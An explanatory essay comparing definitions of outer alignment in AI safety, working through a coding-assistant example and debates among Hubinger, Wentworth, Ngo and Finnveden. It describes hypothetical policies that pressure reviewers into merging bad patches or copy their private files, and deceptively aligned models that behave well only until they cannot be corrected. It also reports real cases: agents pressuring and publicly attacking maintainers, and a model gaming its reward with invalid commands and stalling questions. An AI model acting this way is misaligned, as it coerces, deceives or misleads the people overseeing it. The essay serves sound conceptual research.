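# What "Outer Alignment" and "Outcome-Based Supervision" Mean in AI Safety

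## What is being specified when an AI system is trained?

Outer alignment and outcome-based supervision are terms from AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it. Outer alignment means, roughly, that the objective developers train a system on matches what they want. Outcome-based supervision means, roughly, training a system with feedback on its results rather than on the steps it took to reach them. Researchers use both terms widely but define each in several incompatible ways.

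*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) equates outer alignment failure with goal misspecification: the training objective "does not accurately capture our intentions or values", and harm follows when an AI pursues it. This formulation, which is typical of recent ones, assumes a good deal about what a training objective is and what it would mean for a system to pursue one.

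### Objectives and policies

Developers train a machine learning model by specifying an objective function rather than setting the model's parameters by hand. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the model does well on that function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that first defined outer alignment, describes training this way.

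An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to a model's behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate it with the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The designer wants a model that can pick out the tiles containing a traffic light in any such puzzle. The objective function measures only the model's error rate on a collection of existing puzzles, and training gradually changes the parameters to lower that rate. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives numerical rewards for them, and training changes the system to increase the reward. Rudner and Toner regard "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent, except that training lowers a loss and raises a reward. The word "objective" covers both.

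During training, the objective helps select a model's internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training has finished, the model's output depends on those workings and no longer on the objective.

What training produces is a policy, meaning what the system does in each situation it may meet. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a policy π as a function that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

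J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the ways events may turn out, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Every reward function therefore ranks policies by value. A policy is optimal if no other policy under consideration has a higher value.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for rewards of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. The optimal policy is to clean all three, which earns 6. If the battery lasts for only two rooms, the optimal policy is to clean the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns 5, even though the reward for each room is unchanged. Calling a policy optimal therefore requires specifying which policies are available and, because a policy's value is an average, which situations it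 is averaged over.

Several policies can also be optimal for the same objective. Skalse and colleagues consider an owner who values the three rooms equally, at 1 each, but rewards the robot for the attic alone. The four policies that include cleaning the attic then all score 1, but their value to the owner ranges from 1 for cleaning only the attic to 3 for cleaning the whole house. This objective is good if one good optimal policy is enough, but poor if all of them have to be good.

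A small addition to an objective can greatly change which policy is optimal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted the boat to finish the course as fast as possible. To help the system learn, they gave it an extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The optimal policy was then to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

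However, Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often produces a policy that is worse than optimal, and that better optimisation can suddenly change behaviour. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, was already a familiar test bed when researchers found a cartwheeling motion that outscored all previous performance by so much that it broke the simulator. A claim about an objective's optimal policies therefore describes the objective and does not establish which policy a particular training run will find.

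### Training and deployment

The training distribution is the range of situations a system meets during training, together with how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the range it meets in use. Developers try to keep the two close, with mixed success. Composer, a coding model in the programming tool Cursor, is trained mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

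In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a scoring function s that grades each candidate model on the training data. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on that data and still behave differently on other kinds of data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on the model's inductive biases, its tendency to settle on some solutions more readily than others.

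Two objectives can also match in training and differ elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. One reward function gives 1 for reaching a door, and another gives 1 for reaching something red. In the training mazes, the two functions always give the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, they reward different routes.

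### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

What designers want, what they reward and what they get can all differ, so each has its own name. The ideal objective is a hypothetical one that fully describes the behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective is the one they build into the system. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Shah and colleagues take this scheme from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. Rudner and Toner use it too, but say "specification" instead of "objective". In these terms, outer alignment concerns the gap between the ideal objective and the design objective.

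Rudner and Toner use a workplace example to distinguish three kinds of objective. The leaders of a large organisation want employees to understand a topic better (the ideal objective), so they require every employee to attend a training session once a year (the design objective). The employees attend but mostly ignore the session (the revealed objective). They have complied fully with the rule, but the rule was a proxy, a simpler stand-in for what the leaders cared about.

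An AI system's objective can include more than the formula its designers wrote down. The model Composer often has to issue commands, such as one to read a file, and its developers at first discarded any training example in which such a command was invalid. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. The rule for discarding examples had become part of the objective, although it looked like routine data cleaning.

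Revealed objectives are also hard to determine because behaviour rarely identifies a single one. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the term "behavioral objective", observe that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but that knowing this isn't useful. Shah and colleagues add that the goals consistent with a system's behaviour depend on its environment. For example, the maze agent's behaviour fits two goals when the doors are red but at most one when they are blue.

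### A coding assistant and its reviewer

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant. The assistant writes patches, which are proposed changes to a program, and a human reviewer decides whether to merge each one into the shared code. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for a merge and 0 for a refusal. During training, the reviewer merges every useful patch and refuses every useless one. This example is adapted from *Pop quiz*, in which Rohin Shah asked fellow researchers how they would classify a failure. In his version, the AI ends up forcing captive humans to spend their days merging worthless changes.

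Training might produce any of three policies, called Useful, Pressuring and Weak. Useful writes useful patches in both training and deployment. Pressuring does the same in training, but in deployment it pressures reviewers into merging patches that are mostly useless. Weak is harmless but less skilled, and more of its patches fail.

Two objectives fit the rewards the company gives: M, the share of patches the reviewer merges, and Q, the share that are useful. Shah's scenario allows much the same two readings. The objective could be the probability that a programmer would merge the patch, or a programmer's assessment of how well the patch implements the desired feature.

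| Policy | M in training | Q in training | M in deployment | Q in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pressuring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The training rewards do not show whether the company was rewarding M or Q. The reviewer merges all the useful patches and no others, so the two training columns match in every row, and each reward is correct on either reading. More patches of the same kind would not help, because M and Q would match for those too. Separating them would take a case that training did not contain, in which a reviewer gives in to pressure and merges a bad patch. The company would be rewarding merges if it gave the reward anyway, and usefulness if someone checked the patch and withheld the reward. As Shah points out, asking which it would have done means choosing a hypothetical, and the answer depends on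 the choice. A commenter on *Pop quiz* went further, arguing that a reward nobody gave during training had no influence on the resulting model.

Useful and Pressuring tie for optimal in training under both M and Q. In deployment, Pressuring is optimal under M but comes last under Q, well behind Weak. The training rewards are lower for Weak, which would have done no damage, and give no reason to reject Pressuring. The conflict between M and Q also depends on Pressuring being a possible policy. Without it, they would agree on every remaining policy in deployment as well, and it would make no practical difference which one the company had "really" specified.

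Q simplifies the ideal objective because it ignores what the reviewers go through. Assuming a faultless reviewer is a larger simplification. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The set included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68 per cent of these. They lacked some of the automated checks they normally use, and they rated around 85 per cent of the same patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. Still, a real merge decision is a noisy signal of quality.

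Automated tests would not solve the company's problem. METR also found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the issue they were meant to fix. The models in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a reward for passing tests would be a third objective, distinct from M and Q.

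AI agents have already put pressure on people who review their code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security test in which an agent pressured a real maintainer to approve its code, without success. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts a case outside any test, in which an agent responded to a maintainer's rejection of its patch by publishing a blog post against him. Neither case is evidence that rewarding merges teaches a model to behave this way. A milder case that bears directly on rewards is Composer, which its makers train on users' responses. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues noticed that its rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

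The coding assistant example raises two questions of definition. The first is what makes an objective the right one. If it only has to reward the right things in situations that came up in training, M is as good as Q. M fails if the objective must also rank policies correctly in deployment, but someone must first decide that M, and not Q, was the objective all along. The second question is what makes feedback outcome-based. The reviewer judges a finished patch, which is a result of the assistant's work, but before anyone has relied on the new code. Jackson and colleagues expect that as coding agents take on longer tasks, users will judge "a complete outcome rather than a single edit in isolation". Whether a merge counts as an outcome depends on whether "outcome" means what a system hands over or what happens in the world because of it.

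## How was outer alignment first defined, and how was the definition revised?

Hubinger and colleagues introduced outer alignment in a 2019 paper, together with inner alignment, which concerns trained systems that pursue objectives of their own. The paper was mainly about inner alignment and gave outer alignment only a few sentences. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, published two revised definitions in 2020, both more exact.

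### Mesa-optimisers and the two gaps

The 2019 definitions depend on the concept of an optimiser, a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through settings of a model's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion it uses to choose between models the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is usually a policy's expected total reward.

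Training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it predicts the results of several plans and picks the one it rates highest. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below", and calls the criterion it picks by its mesa-objective. Not every trained model is an optimiser, and image classifiers generally are not. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that worked well in the training environment.

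Biological evolution is an analogy. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. It produced human brains, which make their own plans. But most people do not care how common their genes become, and some choose not to have children. The authors warn that the analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny.

The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and "the intended goal of the programmers". The names come from where the gaps lie, the first wholly within the machine learning system and the second between the system and the people outside it.

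Under these definitions, a system that is not a mesa-optimiser has no inner alignment problem, however badly it behaves in new situations. Hubinger came to see this as a limitation. Commenting on John Wentworth's 2020 post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, he wrote that the original definitions were fairly precise but covered only optimisers, and that people, including him, had begun to use the terms more widely. *Week 3*, a course page hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the wider sense, listing goal misgeneralisation alongside mesa-optimisation as a failure of inner alignment. The informal sense of outer alignment has changed less. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger still described the problem as aligning human goals with the loss function.

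### Alignment at the optimum

The 2019 wording does not explain what closing the outer gap would require. Hubinger thought it too strict to demand that a company that wants useful patches make its reward equal usefulness exactly, even allowing for a change of scale. He also doubted whether anyone could judge an objective by itself, since a trained model's safety also depends on its architecture and the inductive biases of training. He tried anyway because objectives tend to outlast the other parts. Researchers kept training image classifiers long after they had abandoned their original plain network designs, so an objective known to be good might stay useful as methods improve.

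He therefore proposed a test that does not depend on the rest of the training process. A loss function is outer aligned "at optimum" if every possible model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. By "aligned" he meant that the model is at least trying to do what we want, so an aligned model can still make honest mistakes.

The test amounts to a relation between two sets. Let Π be the policies under consideration and D the range of situations over which they are scored. For an objective r, the optimal set is

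Opt(r) = {π in Π : no other policy in Π has a higher expected score on r over D}

If A is the set of aligned policies in Π, then r is outer aligned when

Opt(r) ⊆ A

The condition requires every optimal policy to be aligned, so one aligned optimal policy is not enough. An aligned policy may still score poorly, and the condition does not restrict policies that fall just short of the optimum.

Real training almost never reaches the optimum, but Hubinger argued that alignment at the optimum still matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure that tracks a goal well to stop tracking it once someone pushes hard on the measure. An objective might give good results with today's models and bad ones when stronger models score higher on it. Alignment at the optimum offers some reassurance because it rules out bad results at the highest possible score, though Hubinger acknowledged that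 they could still occur at lower scores.

### Perfect training, infinite data and intent alignment

In November 2020 Hubinger revised the definition so that an objective r is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective, the objective it appears to pursue, would take no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

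Hubinger used "infinite data" to mean that the model has the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, in both training and deployment. For reinforcement learning, he meant that the model follows the optimal policy in the environment it actually experiences. The phrase is misleading because readers may take it to mean an endless supply of training examples.

The coding assistant from the previous section is an example of the effect. Useful and Weak count as aligned, and Pressuring does not. If training and deployment have equal weight, the average scores are as follows.

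| Policy | Average M (merged) | Average Q (useful) | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Pressuring | 0.95 | 0.5 | No |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |

The only optimal policy under M is Pressuring, which is outside the aligned set, so M fails. Q passes because its only optimal policy, Useful, is in the set.

This result does not require weighting training and deployment equally. If deployment makes up a share w of the situations, Pressuring averages 0.9 + 0.1w on M and 0.9 − 0.8w on Q, while Useful averages 0.9 on both. For any w above zero, Q is therefore outer aligned and M is not. If w is zero, only the training scores count, and both M and Q fail because Useful and Pressuring tie. Q is therefore outer aligned only if the average includes deployment. Hubinger includes it, while Wentworth averages over the training data alone.

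### From outer alignment to safe behaviour

Hubinger presented the revised definition as one part of a larger scheme. Its other terms describe trained agents, whereas outer alignment describes an objective.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | Perfect pursuit of the agent's behavioural objective would be impact aligned |
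| Capability robustness | The agent pursues its behavioural objective well even in situations unlike training |
| Objective robustness | Perfect pursuit of the agent's behavioural objective would be impact aligned with the base objective |
| Inner alignment | Perfect pursuit of a mesa-optimiser's mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective |

Three implications connect them:

- inner alignment ⇒ objective robustness
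- outer alignment + objective robustness ⇒ intent alignment
- intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

The scheme divides impact alignment, which is what people ultimately want, into smaller problems. Outer and inner alignment together yield only intent alignment, so an agent could still make mistakes while trying to do what people want. Inner alignment is not always necessary, because a model that does no internal search can still be objective robust.

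On AXRP, Hubinger distinguished capability robustness from objective robustness with a variant of the red-door maze. The developers reward the model for reaching the end of the maze, which a green arrow always marks in training. In deployment, the mazes are larger and the arrow is somewhere in the middle. A model that gets lost lacks capability robustness, while one that navigates expertly to the arrow instead of the end has capability robustness but lacks objective robustness. Neither failure shows a flaw in the objective, because the developers rewarded what they wanted.

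The implications are less certain than the diagram suggests. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* calls some of the main definitions "still unsatisfactory", particularly that of inner alignment. One difficulty is the phrase "impact aligned with the base objective", because impact alignment was defined by human judgement, which an objective cannot supply. If the phrase means that the policy is optimal on the base objective, the second implication holds, because outer alignment covers every optimal policy. If it means only that the policy does tolerably well, the implication fails, because outer alignment places no condition on suboptimal policies.

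A critic challenged the third implication by imagining a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher is intent aligned but causes a catastrophe, so the scheme implies that they lack capability robustness, even though they may be highly competent in almost every situation. The implication holds only if "performs well" means "never makes a catastrophic mistake", but then capability robustness already includes most of the safety that the scheme was supposed to derive.

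### Objections to the definition

An early draft of the November definitions was circular. Hubinger had first called an agent intent aligned if its behavioural objective was aligned with humans. A reader asked what it meant for an objective to be aligned, giving the example of a robot whose only aim is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot just makes good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea, so it was unclear whether the objective counted as aligned. Hubinger responded by defining intent alignment as having an outer aligned behavioural objective, although he had already defined outer alignment in terms of intent alignment. When the circularity came to light, he redefined intent alignment in terms of optimal policies and impact alignment.

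This revision solves the problem because the definitions now ultimately rest on people's judgements about actions. They also classify the chess robot clearly. Even the weak robot is not intent aligned, although it is harmless, because the optimal way to win includes the drugged tea.

However, the revised definition relies heavily on the behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a method of inferring goals from behaviour) would recover. Any system has a trivial objective like the bottle cap's, which is to behave exactly as it does. Under that objective, the agent's actual behaviour is optimal, so intent alignment becomes equivalent to impact alignment. Keeping the two distinct therefore requires a rule for choosing among the objectives that fit the behaviour, and specifying that the inverse reinforcement learning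 is "perfect" does not provide one.

Any model encounters only a finite number of data points, so a lookup table that memorised the best answer to each would have optimal loss. Such a table doesn't seem to be trying to do what anyone wants. If memorising can never count as intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned, because the lookup table is always among the optimal models. One reader suggested requiring optimal performance on all the data a model could ever encounter. Hubinger declined, saying that this was stronger than he needed and harder to define, since it depends on what might have happened.

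The objection is a serious problem for the earlier 2020 version, which counts a model as aligned only if it is trying to do what we want. It is less of a problem for the November version, which judges alignment by behaviour. A coding assistant that looked up a useful patch for every request it ever received would do no harm, and its behaviour would be as consistent with a benign objective as the behaviour of an assistant that understood programming.

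**Infinite data from which distribution?** In the discussion below Wentworth's post, Hubinger explained that he meant the average to cover all data, not just the training data. A commenter replied that this came close to requiring good behaviour under every possible distribution. Some requirement of this kind seems necessary. The commenter gave the example of a robot in a grid world whose reward function gives +100 for walking through lava. If the training grids contain no lava, nothing in training shows that the reward is wrong, so it would count as outer aligned under a definition limited to training data. But under a definition that covers all data, anyone defending an objective would have to argue about every situation that could come up, and the commenter preferred to leave that burden to inner alignment.

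In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden argues that defining optimal performance requires both a loss function and a distribution of data to apply it to. How hard the distribution is to specify depends on where the right answers come from. In chess, a program can check who won, so the optimum is unambiguous. If people label the examples, one can ask how the labeller would have answered a new input. The distribution is much harder to specify for text prediction. The language model GPT-3 learned from internet text, which covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts a user might type, so the optimum depends on a hypothetical larger internet.

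To say what "optimal" means for a system trained on text, Finnveden considers several ways to define the correct distribution. His favourite is to take the histories that could have followed from some past date, with quantum events as the only source of chance, and keep those in which researchers trained the same model on the same data. The correct distribution is then the text in those histories that was not used for training. He thinks the results are sensible but is wary of "how contrived this definition is".

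Hubinger conceded that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept" where it is not. The coding assistant could easily get into such a situation, because the company's rewards cover only merges and refusals. If the assistant found a way to write directly to the shared code, there would be no merge or refusal, so the reward would be undefined. Policies that lead to that situation couldn't be ranked, so the set of optimal policies would be undefined too.

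One reader observed that a loss function can only be outer aligned with respect to some class of models, which the definition had not specified. Hubinger agreed. He had used the class of all functions, which he called obviously too large but fully general. Another reader argued that no objective could meet such a definition. For any optimal model, there is another that first hacks the computer it runs on and then gives exactly the same answers. The loss depends only on the answers, so the second model is also optimal, even though it is plainly not aligned.

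Hubinger replied by counting every channel through which a model affects anything as part of its output. The hack then counts as part of the twin's output, but the tie remains unless the objective penalises the hack. For example, Q passed when there were three policies to choose from, but it fails if a fourth is added, Intrusive, which writes patches as good as Useful's and also copies the reviewers' private files. Q measures only the usefulness of patches, so Intrusive scores 0.9 everywhere and joins Useful in the optimal set. With a rich enough class of policies, an objective is outer aligned only if it penalises every kind of harm that could accompany good work, or makes such harm impossible, as requiring exact imitation of a harmless person might.

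### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser deceptively aligned if it models the base objective well enough to pursue it, but only as a means to a different goal. On AXRP, Hubinger illustrated this with a model whose goal is to reach the green arrows in the maze, but which has learned that training selects for reaching the end. The model goes to the end until no one can correct it, then heads for the arrows.

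Hubinger always classes deceptive alignment as an inner failure, which follows from his definition of the optimum. Once the model turns towards the arrows, it scores lower on the base objective than it could have. Since the average includes deployment, the model falls outside the optimal set and is no evidence against the objective. Pressuring is an example if it behaves well in training only to avoid correction. Under Q it averages 0.5, so it is not optimal and the objective is not at fault. Under M it is optimal, and the outer failure would be the same if the model had no hidden goal.

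"Deceptive" has a narrow meaning here. It excludes a model that learns to mislead its reviewers because the objective rewards doing so, since that is a failure of outer alignment.

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of training algorithms) raises a harder case. Several kinds of model, including deceptive ones, could reach zero loss on a base objective. If a deceptive model later defects, Hubinger's argument applies. But it might never get an opportunity to defect, and its behaviour would then be optimal throughout. The November definition counts such a model as intent aligned because its behaviour fits a harmless objective. Under the earlier definition it is not aligned, since it is not trying to do what anyone wants, so its existence would count against the objective. The rule that deception is never an outer alignment failure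 therefore holds only if alignment is defined by behaviour.

### Imitation, approval and prediction

The definition has mainly been used to compare plans for building advanced AI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed each proposal for outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness: whether developers could afford the method and whether the resulting system would be capable enough. To assess outer alignment, he tried to work out what a perfectly trained model would do.

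In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with help from a model, the model learns to imitate their joint answers, and the cycle repeats. The limit of this process is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a vast tree of people who consult one another. Whether the objective is outer aligned depends on whether such a tree would behave acceptably, which in turn depends on who the people are and what instructions they follow. Hubinger was cautiously optimistic about this.

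Approval-based amplification replaces imitation with a score. The model learns to give answers that the person, again with a model's help, will approve of. This small change makes the limit much harder to analyse, because the tree now contains models as well as people, and each model is trained to get the approval of those below it. A model might win approval with arguments that sound convincing but are wrong. Hubinger concluded that outer alignment would be hard to guarantee. He noted one exception, which is that the limit can be HCH again if the person works out an answer first and then scores the model by how close it comes.

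The hardest cases were two proposals that avoid building agents or modelling people. Microscope AI means training a model to predict data, then studying its internals to learn what it has discovered. STEM AI means training a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger thought both were probably not outer aligned. For microscope AI, he relied on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have generated the data and favours simpler ones. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict accurately for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. But Hubinger allowed that either proposal might still be safe if transparency tools could prevent such optimisation from arising in practice. This is hard to reconcile with his statement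 that outer alignment is a necessary part of any account of how to build safe AI.

Finnveden accepts the definition but disputes that prediction is outer misaligned. Imitating a person means predicting what that person would do, so if prediction is outer misaligned, imitative amplification must be too. He thinks neither is. Hubinger's optimal model has the lowest possible loss on every data point it encounters. A predictor with hidden aims would have to give a worse prediction at some point to further them, and would then no longer be optimal. For example, a model that answers every scientific question correctly cannot use its answers to scheme, because any change would make one of them wrong. On this view, the danger that Christiano described is real but belongs to inner alignment, because it concerns which of the many models that fit the training data the developers end up with.

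A reader complained that this merely changed the definition to make outer alignment easier. Finnveden replied, in the discussion of *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, that the existing definition already had this consequence. His argument is stronger if "optimal" means being right about the data that actually arrive. The opposite conclusion requires "optimal" to mean reasoning ideally from limited data, and he points out that almost no objective would be outer aligned under that definition.

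He does accept that prediction can fail at outer alignment when predictions change what they predict. If people act on a model's forecasts, the model might achieve the lowest loss with forecasts that lead people to make the world more predictable, and a world in which everyone is dead is very predictable. He is also unsure how to apply the definition to microscope AI, because the definition covers only inputs and outputs, while users of microscope AI are interested in the model's internals. One option he suggests is to treat the model and the people studying it as a single system and judge what that system does.

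## Does outer alignment cover only the objective, or also the data, and whose wishes count?

Under Hubinger's 2020 definition, outer alignment depends only on the objective. Other researchers also count the choice of training data as part of outer alignment, so they classify many failures differently. Some definitions require the objective to match the programmers' wishes, while others refer to the wishes of people in general.

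### Failures to generalise

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth argues that if a training process optimises successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure, whether or not the trained system contains its own optimiser.

Wentworth's examples come from evolution, with reproductive fitness as the objective. A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may do badly on the mainland. Viruses do not plan, so the problem isn't an inner optimiser. Fitness on the island was a poor proxy for fitness elsewhere. Wentworth also classifies birth control as an outer alignment failure. A desire for it didn't reduce our ancestors' fitness, because it wasn't available, and it lowers fitness only in the modern environment. Masturbation, by contrast, was always available, and he assumes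 that it reduced fitness slightly even then. Full optimisation would have removed it, so he calls it an inner alignment failure. A commenter suggested that masturbation might have health benefits. If so, it may not be a failure, but the distinction would still hold.

Wentworth calls an objective outer aligned if the policy with the highest expected reward over the training distribution is aligned. If training produces an unaligned policy that achieves this highest reward, outer alignment has failed. With an outer aligned objective, inner alignment can therefore fail only if training does not fully optimise the objective.

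This reverses Hubinger's view of deceptive alignment. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly until deployment can score as well in training as any other model, and Wentworth considers that a flaw in the objective.

Inner alignment still matters on his account, because real training algorithms do not check every possible policy, and an inner optimiser might exploit weaknesses in how they search. Something similar happens in sexual reproduction. Chance normally decides which of a parent's gene variants a child inherits, but some variants raise their own odds of being inherited and can persist even if they make the organism less fit.

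### The objective alone

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that no training environment can include every dangerous situation, so Wentworth's reading would make almost every problem in deployment an outer alignment problem. Ngo added that it might even cover problems that did come up in training, since one could always say they were too rare in the data. Most plausible AI threats involve a system gaining capabilities it did not have in training, so this reading would leave little for the term "inner alignment" to describe.

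Wentworth replied that outer alignment, as he understood it, allows training and deployment to differ, as long as the system is robust to the changes that matter. His example was causal structure learning, which tries to find out what causes what, so that its conclusions still hold when circumstances change. The example shows that his standard is not impossible to meet. But it does not answer Ngo's complaint about classification, because a failure caused by changed circumstances still counts as an outer alignment failure under his definition.

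As Ngo understood the conventional view, bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalisation of it, would have rewarded that behaviour highly. It is an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimiser chose the behaviour to further its own goals. Otherwise, it is a problem of robustness, which is how well a system copes with situations unlike those in its training.

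Wentworth thought his argument also worked on these definitions. He argued that if the reward function rates the bad behaviour highly, outer alignment has failed, and if it doesn't, training has failed to optimise. The second inference doesn't follow. In the coding assistant example, Pressuring's useless patches would score low under Q, but it writes them only in deployment. In training it scores as high as any policy, so even a perfect optimiser might select it. Wentworth's two cases cover every possibility only if outer alignment concerns scores on the training data, which Ngo disputed.

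Ngo concluded that Wentworth took outer alignment to mean choosing both an objective and an environment, while Ngo took it to mean choosing only an objective. Hubinger, who had always meant only the objective, agreed with Ngo. His definition averages over all data so that the choice of training data does not affect whether an objective counts as outer aligned.

Wentworth doubted that averaging over all data achieves this, because the proportions of the data still matter. A system that maximises an average will accept worse results on rare inputs in exchange for better results on common ones. Hubinger answered that in supervised learning, where each input has a correct answer, a perfect model is right on every input, so the proportions don't matter. For reinforcement learning, he said, one can specify the environment that the model will actually encounter.

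Wentworth then pointed out that an input may not determine the answer. A model that predicts cancer from MRI scans has to give the same answer for two patients with identical scans, even if only one is ill. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training data, but only 40 per cent do in deployment. The best yes-or-no answer is "cancer" in training and "no cancer" in deployment, and no amount of training data would reveal the change. Hubinger's definition can handle this case only if it specifies the deployment distribution as well as the objective.

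### Robustness as a separate condition

Wentworth accepted that his version of outer alignment could be split into two conditions:

- **Outer alignment:** the reward function would give good policies high reward if they were evaluated on the deployment distribution.
- **Robustness:** policies that perform well in training also perform well in deployment.

With full optimisation, the two conditions together are supposed to produce an aligned system. In an update to his post, Wentworth said this way of dividing the problem was reasonable but the names were misleading, because a system can fail to generalise without any inner optimiser.

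The first condition must also require good policies to score higher than bad ones. M, which rewards merged patches, meets the condition as written because it gives Useful a high score of 0.9 in deployment, but it gives Pressuring 1.0.

With that correction, the split gives a clear diagnosis if each objective also defines what counts as performing well. Under M, Pressuring scores 0.9 in training and 1.0 in deployment, so it generalises well and only outer alignment fails. Under Q, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so outer alignment holds and robustness fails. The system behaves the same way in both cases, so the diagnosis depends entirely on whether the company's objective was M or Q, and we cannot tell which from its training rewards.

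Another commenter preferred to define outer alignment as having a reward function that encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and robustness or inner alignment as having a learned policy that behaves well in deployment. On this view, developers would not need outer alignment if they could secure good behaviour in deployment some other way. The commenter also suggested a variant in which outer alignment makes an agent useful and inner alignment makes it safe, where inner alignment requires only that the agent's behaviour in deployment not be catastrophic.

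Another proposal in the same discussion requires only that at least one optimal policy be aligned, because its author thought it practically impossible to find an objective whose optimal policies are all aligned. If Intrusive, which copies reviewers' private files, is among the available policies, Q fails Hubinger's test but passes this weaker one, because Useful is still among the optimal policies. An objective that passes the weaker test could produce a good system, but training on it may not.

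### Outer alignment as a property of the data

*How much alignment data will we need in the long run* puts the emphasis on the data rather than the objective. It argues that developers have solved outer alignment if the training data correctly favour aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour. In reply to a reader's question, the author defined this for reinforcement learning as some aligned policy earning a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy.

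Let J_T(π) be the average reward of policy π on the training distribution T. As before, Π is the set of policies under consideration and A is the set of aligned ones. The definition requires a policy π in A such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) for every π′ in Π that is not in A

This definition is close to the others. If an aligned policy outscores every unaligned one, no unaligned policy can be optimal. Conversely, if an optimal policy exists and every optimal policy is aligned, then each optimal policy outscores every unaligned one. The condition is therefore Hubinger's Opt(r) ⊆ A with the average taken over the training distribution alone, which is also how Wentworth reads it.

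The coding assistant fails this test under both objectives, because Useful and Pressuring tie at 0.9 in training and the definition does not allow ties. The definitions compare as follows.

| What outer alignment requires | M (merged) | Q (useful) |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy that does well in training also does well in deployment (Wentworth) | Fails | Fails |
| Every policy that is optimal over all data is aligned (Hubinger) | Fails | Passes |
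| An aligned policy outscores every unaligned one in training | Fails | Fails |
| The reward encourages good behaviour in training | Passes | Passes |

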